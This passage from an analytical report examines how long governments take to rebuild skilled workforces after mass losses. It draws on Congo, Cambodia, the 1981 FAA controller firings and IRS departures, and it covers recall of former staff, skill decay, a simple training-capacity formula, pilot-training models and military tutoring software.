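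A comparison with private companies suggests that the loss of skilled officials mattered a great deal. In 1961 the UN observed that the machinery of government had almost collapsed, while companies in most of the Congo had kept their organization. The companies faced the same disorder, but they may have kept more of their European managers or had more money to protect them. The violence and the lack of skill also shared a cause. Colonial rule had kept Congolese out of senior posts in the civil service and the army, and soldiers mutinied partly because all their officers were European.

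Cambodia had few trained staff even before the Khmer Rouge. In 1963 it had only about 140 trained midwives (*Socio-cultural change in conflict and post conflict settings*). Conflict then continued until 1998 (*Generation gap*, The Cambodia Daily), and large-scale foreign aid began only in the 1990s. Vietnam's role is hard to classify as help or interference, and Cambodians still disagree about whether its troops liberated or invaded the country (Deth, 2009, *The People's Republic of Kampuchea 1979*).

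Poverty makes today's figures hard to interpret. *Improving local health through community health workers in Cambodia* (2017) reports that in 2017, 41 percent of Cambodians lived on, near or below a poverty line of $2 a day, and 170 mothers died for every 100,000 live births, compared with 49 in the wider region. More doctors and midwives would have prevented some of these deaths, but so would better roads, food and clinics.

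Cambodia recently had 1.1 doctors per 10,000 people, or about 1,900 for a population of 17 million. The Southeast Asian average was 7.7 per 10,000. Cambodia's medical schools graduate 600 to 700 people a year, so either the count misses many doctors or many graduates don't practice. Almost everyone who qualified before 1975 would have retired by now, so the present shortage depends mainly on how many doctors the country has trained and kept since 1979. But having so few teachers at the start held those numbers down.

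### What the outside teachers left behind

Foreign teachers can build an experienced core of staff who later train their own successors, as Cambodian psychiatry shows most clearly. The University of Oslo and the International Organization for Migration helped train 26 psychiatrists there between 1994 and 2004, according to *Mental health services in Cambodia*. A Cambodian university took over the three-year course in 2005, and the country later had about 60 psychiatrists.

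That is still only one for every 260,000 people. Training opportunities shrank when the foreign money ended, and Cambodia has trained no psychiatric nurses since 2006. The foreign teachers had solved the shortage of trainers, but by 2012 an estimated 30 percent of the psychiatrists had stopped treating patients with mental illness, many of them to take jobs in other specialties or with aid organizations.

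Congo's administration school had operated for only ten years when President Mobutu's government abolished it in 1971, after student protests, and moved its students to a university in another city. A successor opened in 2001. The class that started in 2015 was the first there to have Belgian administrators as teachers, according to the Egmont Institute's *Partnership with the National School for Public Administration*. In 2025 Belgian and Congolese experts were still writing the school's curriculum together, according to the institute's *Closing of ENA RDC Traineeships and Validation of the Revised Curriculum* (2025). The loss of skilled officials in 1960 can't explain all of this, because the government closed the first school. Foreign help also doesn't prove dependence, since many countries exchange officials for training.

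In both Congo and Cambodia, outsiders could restore a service faster than they could train local people to run it. Congo could borrow controllers from abroad and send its medical assistants to France, and Cambodia could learn psychiatry from Norwegians, so nobody had to rediscover how to do the work. We therefore can't tell from these cases how long recovery would take if a skill had disappeared everywhere, as it might if AI took over a job worldwide.

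## Can the people who left be called back?

Some can be called back, and they retrain much faster than new recruits. Air traffic controllers who won their jobs back after the 1981 firings took four to six months to recertify, while new hires took about three years. But recall usually recovers only a small part of a lost workforce. The FAA eventually rehired about 850 of the more than 11,000 strikers it had fired. By January 2026 the IRS had brought back 422 of the more than 21,000 employees who had taken deferred resignation. In both cases, the main limit was how few people the agency invited or accepted rather than how much they had forgotten.

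### Who wanted to return in 1986

Five years after the strike, Congress was considering a bill to let the FAA rehire some of the fired controllers and asked GAO to survey them and the people still at work. GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1986) reports that 94 percent of the fired controllers who answered were interested in returning. Nearly all had found other jobs, but 70 percent earned less than they would have at the FAA. Only about 4 percent were directing air traffic, mostly for the armed forces.

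The 94 percent figure probably overstates interest in returning. GAO had no working address for 320 of the 800 people in its sample, and it found some of the others through a successor to the strikers' union, whose members may have been keener to return. It therefore projected its results to only 5,909 of the 11,019 people on the FAA's list. Even if nobody else was interested, that still implies that about 5,550 people wanted to return, or half of everyone fired.

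Location was a bigger obstacle. Of those who answered, 91 percent would return to their old facility, but only 23 percent would return if they had no say in where the FAA sent them. The agency most needed staff at places like the New York center, where few people wanted to work. By the same projection, about 1,360 strikers would have gone anywhere. Some of them had been trainees, but the total is still more than the roughly 1,200 certified controllers the FAA was adding each year.

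### How long retraining took

The best evidence comes from about 500 controllers who won their jobs back on appeal between August 1981 and January 1985. The 47 in GAO's sample said they had taken 4.1 months on average to recertify. Facility managers reported an average of 6.1 months for 142 people, ranging from one month to 24. One controller took nine months but spent only 160 hours of that in on-the-job training, and blamed a disorganized training program for the rest.

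Of the 161 reinstated controllers that managers listed, at least 142, or 88 percent, requalified. GAO could not tell whether the other 19 had failed, quit or moved elsewhere. Even 88 percent is more than twice the rate for recruits who entered the academy in the first years after the strike.

By 1986 the remaining strikers had been away longer than anyone in the reinstated group. They thought they would need three months to requalify on all their old positions. Only 9 percent of the serving workforce thought that would be enough, and the middle estimate was 10 to 12 months. Both sides had reasons to skew their guesses, the strikers downward and their opponents upward, so the actual time was probably somewhere in between.

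### Opposition from the people who stayed

About 60 percent of serving controllers, supervisors and staff opposed rehiring any of the strikers, as did 85 percent of managers at the largest facilities. People hired since the strike were more opposed (69 percent) than those who had worked through it (57 percent), perhaps because they owed their jobs to the firings. Opposition was lower among staff who thought their facility was short of controllers (45 percent) than among those who thought it had enough (74 percent).

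Opponents of rehiring the strikers mostly worried about morale and bad feeling between strikers and non-strikers. They also thought there was no fair way to choose whom to take back, and that the strikers had already had their chance to return in the 48 hours Reagan gave them. Only 20 percent of opponents gave safety as a major reason.

Ten percent of the workforce said they would probably or definitely quit or retire if fired controllers came to their facility. If they had all left, the FAA might have lost about as many people as it gained from the strikers willing to work anywhere. Responses from facilities that had already taken controllers back suggest that the anger would have faded. About half the staff there said their morale had suffered at first, but only 30 percent said it still was. GAO (1987) reported the next summer that the FAA had considered rehiring but that most of its staff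 opposed it, and the ban stayed in place.

### Twelve years later

President Clinton lifted the ban in August 1993, keeping a campaign promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Lifts Ban on Fired Air Controllers* (1993). That spring, the new controllers' union had estimated that more than 3,000 of the strikers would like to return, as the Los Angeles Times' *End to Ban on Air Controllers Is Urged* reported. According to the aviation news outlet AIN, 5,500 applied. GAO's survey implies a similar number for 1986, so interest seems to have lasted.

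But the FAA had finished its large-scale hiring the year before and now needed few people. At one point it had rehired only about 40 strikers, while nearly 5,000 were still asking for their jobs back, according to Aviation Week's *Fired Controllers Still Press to Regain Their Jobs*. Clinton later ordered the agency to rehire at least 250 more, starting with its fiscal 1997 budget (Aviation Week's *President Directs FAA To Hire Large Number Of Former PATCO Controllers*).

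Airways puts the total rehired at about 850 by 2006, or 15 percent of the applicants and 7 percent of everyone fired. Other counts are lower. AIN's *Patco Is Alive if Not So Well* (2007) reports that the strikers' old union accused the FAA of turning away thousands of people because of their age and sued the agency.

The long ban also kept experienced controllers away from the recruits who could have learned from them. Don Brown, a controller hired after the strike, told AIN that the strikers had known "the reasons behind the rules" and that the FAA had been too busy restaffing to teach those reasons. If the agency had called back even a thousand strikers in the mid-1980s, some could have worked beside the trainees.

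### Return offers at the tax agency

The IRS tried recall much sooner. Within a year of the first resignation offers, it invited back 1,262 of the more than 21,000 people approved to leave, or about 6 percent. TIGTA found that 422 of those invited, a third, had returned by January 2026. Few could have forgotten much in that time, so the rest presumably stayed away for other reasons, such as a new job or retirement. Unlike the fired controllers, they had also chosen to leave.

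The IRS also reversed some dismissals. Of the 7,315 probationary employees who received termination notices in early 2025, 2,835 (39 percent) were back at work by the following January, and another 61 were in the process of returning. More might have returned if the agency had not also been paying people to leave. After a court ruled that the agency had to reinstate the probationary employees, 3,237 of them took the paid departure instead.

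Reversing a layoff before people have moved on is much easier. The IRS sent layoff notices to about 1,600 other employees in two rounds in 2025. Courts blocked both, and TIGTA reports that the employees went back to work.

West Germany's dismissed officials also returned within a few years, once the government wanted them.

### How quickly skills fade

Psychologists measure skill decay by testing people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 1,344 such comparisons from 457 reports on skills that involve some physical action. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and speed by 0.06. People had lost half their gain in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gain in speed after about 13 months.

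Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, an earlier version of the analysis, gives the predicted loss for longer breaks, in standard deviations:

| What the test scored | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Speed | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.66 |
| Both together | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.07 |

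A loss of one standard deviation would drop an average performer to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

How quickly skills fade also depends on the type of task. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks, such as medical procedures, than on tasks invented for the laboratory. Skill at complex tasks also seemed to last longer than skill at simple ones, though this result was less consistent. An earlier meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found the greatest decay in tasks that took moderate thought and little physical effort. This suggests that office skills may be especially prone to decay, though the same analysis found only modest decay in complex tasks.

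These figures are a poor guide to how much skill someone loses after doing a job for ten years and then leaving it for five. Nearly half of the breaks Tatel studied lasted less than a week, and only 14 of 493 lasted more than a year. Most participants had also learned the task only recently. Extending the trend to 15 years would give a loss of more than 14 standard deviations, far more than anyone gains from training.

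It isn't clear whether skill loss levels off over time. In a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which Tatel reproduces, the loss was 1.03 standard deviations after breaks of six months to a year and only slightly more, 1.27, after longer breaks. When Tatel repeated the calculation for physical skills alone, the loss in accuracy after more than a year was 2.51 standard deviations. Both figures for breaks of more than a year are based on fewer than ten results.

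When former workers are called back, how fast they relearn matters more than how much they have forgotten. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) studied 126 former soldiers, mostly combat engineers, who had been out of the US Army for between seven months and more than ten years. The army gave them five days of retraining.

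Among the engineers, time away made no consistent difference to what they remembered, how much they gained from the retraining or how well they then did the tasks. Earlier experience did matter, as 75 percent of those who had served a full tour passed a knowledge test, compared with 53 percent of those who had only completed their initial training. Aptitude mattered even more, with 93 percent of those with higher aptitude scores passing, compared with 47 percent of those with lower scores.

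The army called up the most recent leavers first. These results suggest that an agency should sometimes prefer an experienced worker who left three years ago to a beginner who left last year. But the soldiers were volunteers relearning set procedures, and it may be harder to relearn how to judge a suspicious tax return. The work can also change while people are away. Someone returning to the IRS now would have to learn the extensive tax changes that Congress passed in 2025.

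### Why the recall pool shrinks

The number of people an agency can recover depends on how many left and on three shares:

people recovered = leavers × share young enough × share willing × share who requalify

Ageing is the easiest of these to predict. Willingness to return depends on people's new careers, but also on how they felt about the old job. Steinberg (1991), in *Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Call-Up*, surveyed 3,051 reservists whom the US Army had recalled for the Gulf War, nearly all of them involuntarily. Most had civilian jobs, 60 percent expected to earn less, and 61 percent had felt negative about the call-up. Yet the willing and the unwilling did not differ in whether they had a job or lost income. Those who had liked their army work and left the service feeling good about it were more positive about the call-up. A civilian agency can't order anyone back, so it has more reason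 to part with people on good terms.

Suppose 1,000 fully proficient workers aged 30 to 60, spread evenly by age, leave by choice, and the agency will not rehire anyone over 60. Suppose also that after one year a third would accept an offer to return, as at the IRS, and about 90 percent of those would requalify, as at the FAA. The retraining times after one and five years come from the FAA survey. The other acceptance and requalification rates, and the retraining time after 15 years, are guesses.

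| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young enough | 97% | 83% | 50% |
| Willing, of those young enough | 33% | 25% | 10% |
| Requalify, of those willing | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| People recovered | About 290 | About 170 | About 25 |
| Retraining time | 5 months | 11 months | 2 years |

If the agency had fired the workers against their will, more of them might want to return. The controllers' applications suggest that half would be willing. If that share stayed the same however long the agency waited, it would get back about 435 people after one year, 330 after five and 125 after 15. Even if everyone were willing and nobody had forgotten anything, half of them would be too old after 15 years.

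The calculation also assumes that the agency invites everyone back and has a job for each of them. The FAA had many vacancies while it refused to rehire the strikers, but few were left by the time it was allowed to rehire them.

An agency can slow the loss of skill by keeping former staff in practice. Tatel found that accuracy faded more slowly when people had even occasional chances to perform a task, so a few paid days of work each year might help. The agency also needs to know where its former staff live. Five years after the strike, the FAA's computer file had no address for 3,634, or a third, of the controllers it had fired.

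## How can the rebuilding time of a whole workforce be estimated?

A workforce takes longer to rebuild than one recruit takes to train, because the people who can do the work also have to teach it. If few of them remain, the agency can train only a small group of recruits at first, and must wait for them to qualify before it can train a larger one. When about a third of a workforce remains, as in US air traffic control in 1981, a simple calculation gives a rebuilding time of 7 to 16 years, even if each recruit takes only three years to train.

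### The shortage of trainers

The National Academies found that the main limit on expanding controller training was a shortage of former controllers willing to teach. Nearly all the academy's instructors had reached 56, the age at which controllers must stop directing traffic. Many other former controllers did not want to go to Oklahoma City for a part-time job, and some who did go left after teaching one class. About 150 of the FAA's 313 facilities also need former controllers, because they use a contractor for classroom and simulator lessons.

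In its 2026 plan, the FAA also called training capacity "the primary constraint on workforce growth." It asked Congress for $95.4 million to hire 2,300 trainees in fiscal 2027, according to AVweb's *FAA Budget Request Seeks 2,300 Controller Trainees*. But money to hire trainees doesn't provide more instructors to teach them. In February 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general announced an audit of controller training, citing a lack of instructors, an outdated curriculum and an academy failure rate above 30 percent.

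Low hiring in earlier years contributed to the shortage. The academy could take about 1,800 trainees a year, but the FAA hired an average of only about 1,200 a year after 2010, so the academy seldom needed a full teaching staff. It let some contract instructors go during the pandemic. An agency that cuts hiring can therefore lose instructors as well as recruits.

Colleges can take over some of the teaching. By September 2025 the FAA had approved 11 programs at 10 schools whose graduates can skip the academy. Those graduates still need on-the-job training from a certified controller at their facility, so the number of experienced controllers limits how many can finish. To get more training from those controllers, the FAA sets how many hours of training each trainee should get a week, and it has moved out some managers who gave training too low a priority.

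### A simple formula

The formula below is an illustration, not a published model. It follows the number of fully proficient workers through one training period at a time. Over each period, that number is multiplied by g:

g = (1 − a)^T + p × m

- T is the length of the training period in years.
- a is yearly attrition among proficient workers.
- p is the pass rate.
- m is the number of trainees for each experienced worker in one training period.

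The first part of the formula counts the experienced workers who stay, and the second counts the trainees who qualify. If the workforce has to grow by a factor of F, the time it needs is:

years = T × ln F ÷ ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and dividing one logarithm by the other gives the number of training periods.

Suppose training takes three years, 5 percent of experienced workers leave each year, 70 percent of trainees pass, and each experienced worker trains one person in each three-year period. Of every 100 experienced workers, about 86 remain after three years, and 70 newcomers have joined them. The workforce has grown by 56 percent, so g is 1.56. A core of 4,669 controllers would grow to about 7,270 after three years and 11,320 after six, and would reach 13,000 in about seven.

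| Experienced core at the start | Years to reach the target, m = 1 | Years to reach the target, m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 36% of the target (4,669 of 13,000) | 7 | 16 |
| 10% | 16 | 37 |
| 1% | 31 | 73 |
| None | Never | Never |

The formula assumes continuous growth. If trainees instead arrived in one class every three years, the third class would not finish until year nine, so the seven-year estimate is a little low.

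Halving the number of trainees more than doubles the rebuilding time, because the same share of experienced workers leaves either way. With these figures, an agency needs about one trainee for every five experienced workers to stay the same size, and with fewer it will shrink however long it waits.

The estimate also depends on the pass rate, training time and attrition. With one trainee per experienced worker (m = 1), a pass rate of 50 percent would lengthen the rebuilding time from seven years to ten. Training that took 4.3 years, as at the FAA's en route centers, would lengthen it from seven years to eleven. Attrition of 7 percent, which is closer to the FAA's present rate, would add about six months at m = 1 but five years with one trainee for every two experienced workers (m = 0.5).

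An agency with no experienced workers can't start without outside teachers, since zero multiplied by any g is still zero. If it borrowed 1,000 teachers who stayed throughout and each trained one person every three years, it would need about 16 years to produce 13,000 workers. Classroom teachers can each train several people at once, as in Congo, where three foreign instructors taught 27 air traffic controllers together. But on-the-job training for controllers is usually one to one.

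### How well does it fit the recovery after 1981?

If each experienced controller trained one newcomer per period, the formula gives 1988 as the year the workforce recovered from the controllers' strike. But the FAA had fewer than 9,900 certified controllers that year and probably did not return to its pre-strike number until the first half of the 1990s.

Part of the error comes from the starting figure, which includes some trainees. With the 3,400 certified controllers as the starting figure and the pre-strike 13,205 as the target, the formula gives about nine years at m = 1 and 22 years at m = 0.5. The nine-year figure is close to the historical record only because two errors partly cancel out.

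First, the formula predicts too slow a recovery in the early years. The number of certified controllers rose from 3,400 to 9,528 in about five years, but the formula gives seven years at m = 1. It would match the record if each experienced controller took on about 1.4 trainees. This fits Broach's figures, which show 5,136 trainees entering the system in 1982 and 1983, or about 1.5 for each remaining certified controller. The FAA could manage so many partly because it had cut traffic and supervisors were filling in.

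The formula overestimates how fast the workforce grew in the late 1980s. It assumes that the agency keeps taking on more trainees as its core grows, but by 1988 the FAA had only about 0.4 trainees for each certified controller. It had already met its reduced goal for total headcount, which included trainees, so it had less reason to hire. With m at 0.4, the formula gives a gain of about 400 certified controllers a year, or just under 300 if attrition was 7 percent, but the actual gain was about 165.

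So the experienced staff who remained seem to have determined the pace of rebuilding only for the first few years. After that, it depended more on how many people the FAA chose to hire and how many it lost.

### What the formula leaves out

Adding trainees doesn't always add graduates. If an agency raises m from 1 to 1.5 and crowding cuts its pass rate from 70 to 45 percent, it will produce slightly fewer qualified workers than before, at a higher cost. The formula treats m and p as independent, so it can't show at what value of m this happens. Crowding probably lowered pass rates after 1981, but nobody knows by how much.

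Teaching also takes experienced workers away from their regular work. If 4,669 experienced workers each spent one day a week with trainees, the agency would lose the equivalent of about 930 full-time workers. It could cut its services, as the FAA did in 1981, or rely on overtime, which may cause more workers to leave. Trainees make up for some of the lost time once they can do part of the job alone.

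The formula also assumes that people can teach as soon as they qualify. Newly qualified workers may be poor teachers, and an agency that waits a year or two before using them as trainers will grow more slowly.

Some offices may not be recovering even when the national average improves. In September 2025 the radar facility for Northern California had 121 certified controllers, a target of 170, and only 18 people in training. The FAA expected 24 of its certified controllers to leave by the end of fiscal 2028, so even if all 18 trainees passed, the facility would shrink unless more people arrived. New York's radar facility had 112 certified controllers and a target of 160, but it had 71 people in training and expected to lose 37 controllers. It could come much closer to its target if most of its trainees passed, though it has a poor training record.

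Surplus staff elsewhere may not help fill a shortage. The National Academies found that in fiscal 2024, airport towers and radar rooms that were more than 15 percent above their staffing targets employed a total of 1,728 people. But eight en route centers were more than 15 percent below target, and no center had a surplus. Few controllers move from towers and radar rooms to the centers, because they need so much extra training.

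### Models of pilot training

The US Air Force has studied this problem for longer, because its fighter squadrons also train newcomers on the job. New pilots join a squadron after basic training and gain experience by flying with experienced pilots. RAND researchers have modeled how many newcomers a squadron can absorb.

*The Air Force Pilot Shortage* (Taylor, Moore and Roll, 2000) shows how a squadron with enough pilots can still become steadily less experienced, a process it calls a "slippery slope." A squadron can fly only a limited number of training flights, and an experienced pilot has to take part in almost all of them. As newcomers replace experienced pilots, each newcomer gets fewer flights and takes longer to become experienced. Meanwhile, experienced pilots keep leaving, so fewer remain to teach the next group.

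The share of experienced pilots seemed to settle at a stable level when the calculation ignored the slowdown in training, but it kept falling when the slowdown was included. The simple formula above has the same weakness as the first calculation, because it assumes that training takes the same time however many trainees there are.

The Air Force had wanted at least 45 percent of each squadron's pilots to be experienced and had set a minimum of 40 percent, which allows 1.5 newcomers for each experienced pilot. Taylor and colleagues concluded that keeping experience steady near these levels would be extremely hard. In April 1999 the Air Force raised its goal to between 55 and 60 percent and, despite a pilot shortage, limited the number of new fighter pilots to 330 a year. It also planned to send 30 of them to gain experience in the National Guard and Reserve, whose units had more experienced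 pilots. The researchers had estimated that sending 40 a year would essentially remove the slowdown.

Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a similar rule, with 45 percent new pilots and 55 percent experienced ones, or about 0.8 newcomers for each experienced pilot. With that ratio, rebuilding the controller workforce in the first example would take between eight and nine years instead of seven.

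It is uncertain how well the comparison holds. Trainee controllers also learn by handling live traffic, which is limited, so cutting flights to protect a short-staffed facility would give them less practice. But the National Academies found that facilities with a small share of certified controllers did not generally take longer to train people, though the largest ones might. This may be partly because the FAA has largely followed advice from 2014 not to send trainees to facilities with too few controllers to teach them.

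Later models of pilot training are more detailed. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Lara, 2024) simulates a single squadron over time, with some events determined randomly, such as when each pilot becomes eligible for the next stage of training. The model measures how long a newcomer takes to qualify to lead other aircraft, and how many newcomers can become experienced pilots each year. Lara used it to test dropping a minimum number of flights for F-16 pilots and reorganizing the training of F-22 pilots. Both changes improved on current practice, to different degrees.

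Such models can also show how changing the definition of an experienced worker affects the time needed to become one. Walsh, Taylor and Ausink (2019), in *Independent Review and Assessment of the Air Force Ready Aircrew Program*, found that a new definition based on the number of flights might lengthen that time for pilots.

These models are better than the simple formula at showing how trainees and teachers affect each other. But they need detailed records of individual flights and qualifications, and they describe squadrons that are still operating. There seems to be no comparable model for a civilian agency that has lost most of its staff.

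### Why 6,900 hires add about 600 controllers

Once an agency has a large experienced core, a shortage of training places can limit rebuilding more than a shortage of on-the-job trainers. With 8,000 certified controllers and m = 1, the FAA would have to send about 2,700 trainees a year to its facilities. If a third of recruits failed at the academy, the FAA would need to hire 4,000 a year, far more than the record 2,235 of fiscal 2026.

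The FAA plans to hire 6,900 people from fiscal 2026 to 2028, but it expects the number of certified controllers to rise by 618 over that period, from 10,694 to 11,312. The table, calculated from the FAA's forecasts, accounts for the difference.

| Use of the 6,900 hires | Number |
|---|---|
| Offset failures and departures at the academy | 2,288 |
| Offset failures and departures during facility training | 635 |
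| Replace certified controllers who retire | 717 |
| Replace those who resign, are removed or die | 501 |
| Replace those promoted | 645 |
| Replace those who move to other posts | 521 |
| Increase the number of people still in training | 974 |
| Increase the number of certified controllers | 618 |

The numbers add up to 6,899 because of rounding. They are flows through the workforce and do not track particular recruits, since many of the people who certify by 2028 joined before 2026. Most of those hired in 2027 and 2028 will finish after 2028, so the gain of 618 understates the eventual gain from the hiring.

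A third of hires fail at the academy, the largest source of attrition. Cutting that share to 22 percent would send about 760 more people to the facilities over three years, more than the expected gain in certified controllers. But those people would then need on-the-job trainers.

The agency can also reduce its losses by persuading experienced staff to stay. In fiscal 2025 it spent about $12.3 million on bonuses for almost 400 controllers and supervisors who were eligible to retire, or about $31,000 each. Many would probably have stayed anyway, since only 24 percent of controllers retire in their first year of eligibility. If a quarter of the 400 would otherwise have left, the bonuses cost more than $120,000 per person retained.

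When training places set the limit, a different calculation works better than the first formula:

certified next year = certified this year × (1 − a) + K

The FAA's forecasts imply that K, the number of people who certify each year, is about 1,000. With annual attrition of 7 percent, this gives about 11,400 certified controllers at the end of fiscal 2028, close to the FAA's own figure. At these rates, the workforce cannot grow past about 14,300, because at that size the losses equal the gains.

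The FAA expects to end fiscal 2028 about 1,250 certified controllers short of its reduced target of 12,563. If 1,000 people a year continued to certify, it would reach the target around 2036. If the extra trainees raised that number to 1,200 starting in fiscal 2029, it would do so in early 2032. So far the agency is slightly ahead of its plan. Daleo reported a shortfall of about 1,500 for August 2026, which implies almost 11,100 certified controllers, and the FAA had expected 10,968 by the end of September.

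The official shortage may end sooner because the FAA is changing how it measures its workforce. AIN's *FAA Cuts 2,000 from Certified Controller Goal in 2026 Hiring Plan* reports that the agency will now give trainees partial credit for the work they do. This is a reasonable way to judge whether a facility can handle its traffic, but it doesn't increase the number of people who can teach.

### Estimating another agency's recovery

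The same method can give a rough range for any agency that knows who is fully proficient:

1. Choose a target and count the fully proficient workers who remain. Divide the target by that number to get F. Do this separately for groups that can't easily replace each other.
2. Calculate attrition among proficient workers from several recent years. Include promotions and transfers, which make up almost half of the FAA's expected losses of certified controllers. Retirements make up only 30 percent.
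3. Follow everyone who started training in one past year to find the pass rate and the average training time. Choose a year long enough ago that almost nobody is still in training, and measure both from the same starting point.
4. Look for a period when trainees were qualifying on time, and count the trainees for each experienced worker. If there are no records, try 0.5 and 1.
5. Calculate g. If it is 1 or less, the workforce won't recover without more trainees, better retention or outside help.
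6. Check whether the agency has enough applicants, classroom places and money for that many trainees. If it doesn't, estimate how many people can qualify each year and use the second calculation.
7. Add the time it takes to hire the first recruits, then repeat the calculation with better and worse figures to get a range.

The starting point matters most for the pass rate. Of the people the FAA hired in fiscal 2019, 61 percent had certified and 9 percent had failed at a facility when the National Academies checked. Among those who had either certified or failed at a facility, the pass rate was about 87 percent. The 61 percent figure is right for estimating how many people to hire, and the 87 percent figure for estimating how many trainees each facility needs.

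Many agencies will struggle with the third step. GAO found that the FAA had collected data on each stage of hiring and training but had not analyzed why people dropped out. In May 2026 the Transportation Department told GAO that the FAA had built a dashboard combining these data. GAO is still checking whether the dashboard is adequate.

Estimates for the tax agency's revenue agents vary widely with the ratio of trainees to experienced agents. The IRS lost about a third of its revenue agents in a year, so it would need to increase the number who remain by half. These estimates assume three years of training, 5 percent attrition and a 70 percent pass rate, all of which are guesses for this job. With one trainee for every two experienced agents, the IRS would need between six and seven years. With one for every four, it would need about 38, because the new agents would barely outnumber those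 leaving. With one for each experienced agent, the formula gives less than three years, but rebuilding can't take less time than training the first recruits.

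## Could AI tutors and simulators shorten the rebuilding?

AI tutors and simulators could considerably shorten the classroom and practice stages of training, but those stages are often the smaller part of it. If they took up 18 months of a five-year training period, halving them would save nine months. The workforce would recover much sooner if the software also reduced the hours each recruit needs with an experienced worker, but there is little evidence of how much it can reduce them.

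The best evidence from skilled public work comes from two computer tutors for US military technicians. Programmers wrote the rules for both by hand, long before today's chatbots.

### The Navy's Digital Tutor

The Navy's information systems technicians keep ships' computers and networks running. About 2,000 new sailors a year trained for the job, yet ships' technicians still referred about 5,000 faults a year to civilian experts on shore because they couldn't fix them themselves. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for software meant to teach recruits in 16 weeks what usually took years at sea. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) evaluated the software for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the government.

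The designers first auditioned human experts by having each one tutor a student for half an hour, and chose 24. These experts taught most of a 16-week course one-on-one while the project recorded what they and their students said. Engineers then worked with some of the experts to turn the recordings into software. Finding the experts and running this first course used about half of the money for developing the software.

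Recruits practiced on the same software the fleet used, and the tutor tracked each step they took. It prompted them to explain their reasoning and rarely gave them the answer or a direct hint. Those who finished a topic early got harder problems. Navy instructors stayed in the room to answer questions the software couldn't handle and led a two-hour study hall each day.

Twelve of these recruits competed in the final test in 2012 against 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience.

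| Test | Digital Tutor, 16 weeks | Classroom, 35 weeks | Experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting, average team score | 132 | 50 | 70 |
| Harmful changes left behind, per problem tried | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Written test, out of 349 | 272 | 164 | 132 |
| Interview with senior technicians, out of 5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Network design, average rating out of 5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
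| Security exercise, share of points | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The troubleshooting test lasted two and a half days, with four teams of three from each group. The tutored teams solved 65 percent of the hard problems they tried, while the experienced teams solved 33 percent and the classroom teams 17 percent. The differences in network design and harmful changes are less certain because so few teams took part.

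The Navy made the comparison demanding in some ways. Commanders chose experienced technicians whom their ships relied on, and the classroom group was the first 12 students in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam. But the troubleshooting problems came from faults that ships had referred ashore, so experienced technicians tended to find them difficult. The written test also favored recent students, because technicians on large ships often specialize and forget or never learn other parts of the job.

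The experienced teams did best in the security exercise. The Navy had recalled the security expert soon after the human-taught course began, and his substitutes mostly lectured. The designers therefore had no good one-on-one teaching to copy, and the tutor they produced was weaker in that subject.

A later project tested the training outside the Navy. Of 100 veterans who began an 18-week version, 97 finished, and the 86 who looked for jobs earned an average starting salary of $73,000, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (2017). That was typical pay for someone with three to five years' experience, though few of the veterans had worked in the field before.

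### The Air Force's Sherlock

Sherlock taught technicians to find faults in the electronics of F-15 fighter jets and in the large test stations used to check them. The repair shops that trained these technicians had to keep planes flying, so they gave the hardest faults to their most experienced people. Beginners could go years without much practice on difficult problems. Sherlock gave them 34 such problems on a simulated test station, with hints when they asked.

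In the first field test, researchers put 32 technicians into pairs of similar ability and randomly chose one of each pair to use the tutor, while the other continued normal training. Parker reports in *Success in Tutoring Electronic Troubleshooting* that after about 20 hours, the tutored group scored roughly 20 points higher on a test in which technicians talked through how they would find a fault. The tutored group had an average of 28 months' experience but scored about as well as technicians with nine and a half years. Five to six months later, it was still about 15 points ahead of the untutored group.

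A second version tested people on equipment they had never seen. *Cognitive Technology Extends the Work Environment and Accelerates Learning in Complex Jobs* (Gott, 1995) compared 18 tutored technicians with 23 untutored ones and 13 masters, who averaged just over ten years' experience.

| Test | Tutored | Untutored | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken test, first problem | 95 | 59 | 85 |
| Spoken test, second problem | 91 | 58 | 86 |
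| Written test | 87 | 75 | 86 |
| Spoken test, unfamiliar equipment | 82 | 55 | 91 |
| Written test, unfamiliar equipment | 80 | 72 | 88 |

The tutored technicians slightly outscored the masters on the equipment they had practiced on, but the masters did better on unfamiliar equipment. Some of what the technicians learned from the tutor carried over to new machines, but the masters' ten years of experience carried over better. Technicians tend to swap out parts when they run out of ideas, and the tutored group swapped out far fewer. It did no better than the untutored group at avoiding unsafe actions.

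Fletcher and Morrison cite an estimate that 20 to 25 hours with the Sherlock tutor improved technicians' performance on rare, difficult faults about as much as four years on the job. Technicians also learn routine repairs and how the shop runs, which the tests didn't cover, so the estimate doesn't show that 25 hours of tutoring can replace four years of work.

### Why other agencies didn't copy them

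By April 2013 the Navy had transferred its tutor to its training center for these technicians, according to the Navy's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2013), and the first course there produced 18 graduates, the Navy News Service reported. But each tutor covered only one job, so an agency that wanted one for tax audits would have had to build it almost from scratch.

Cost was the main obstacle, even though Fletcher and Morrison report an estimate that classroom training would cost about 62 percent more per technician than the tutor, counting the seven years of experience needed to reach the same level. An agency has to pay for the tutor before it trains anyone, and the savings come years later, often in another department's budget. The first version of Sherlock also ran on specialized Xerox computers, so the Air Force had to have it rebuilt for ordinary PCs before repair shops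 could use it.

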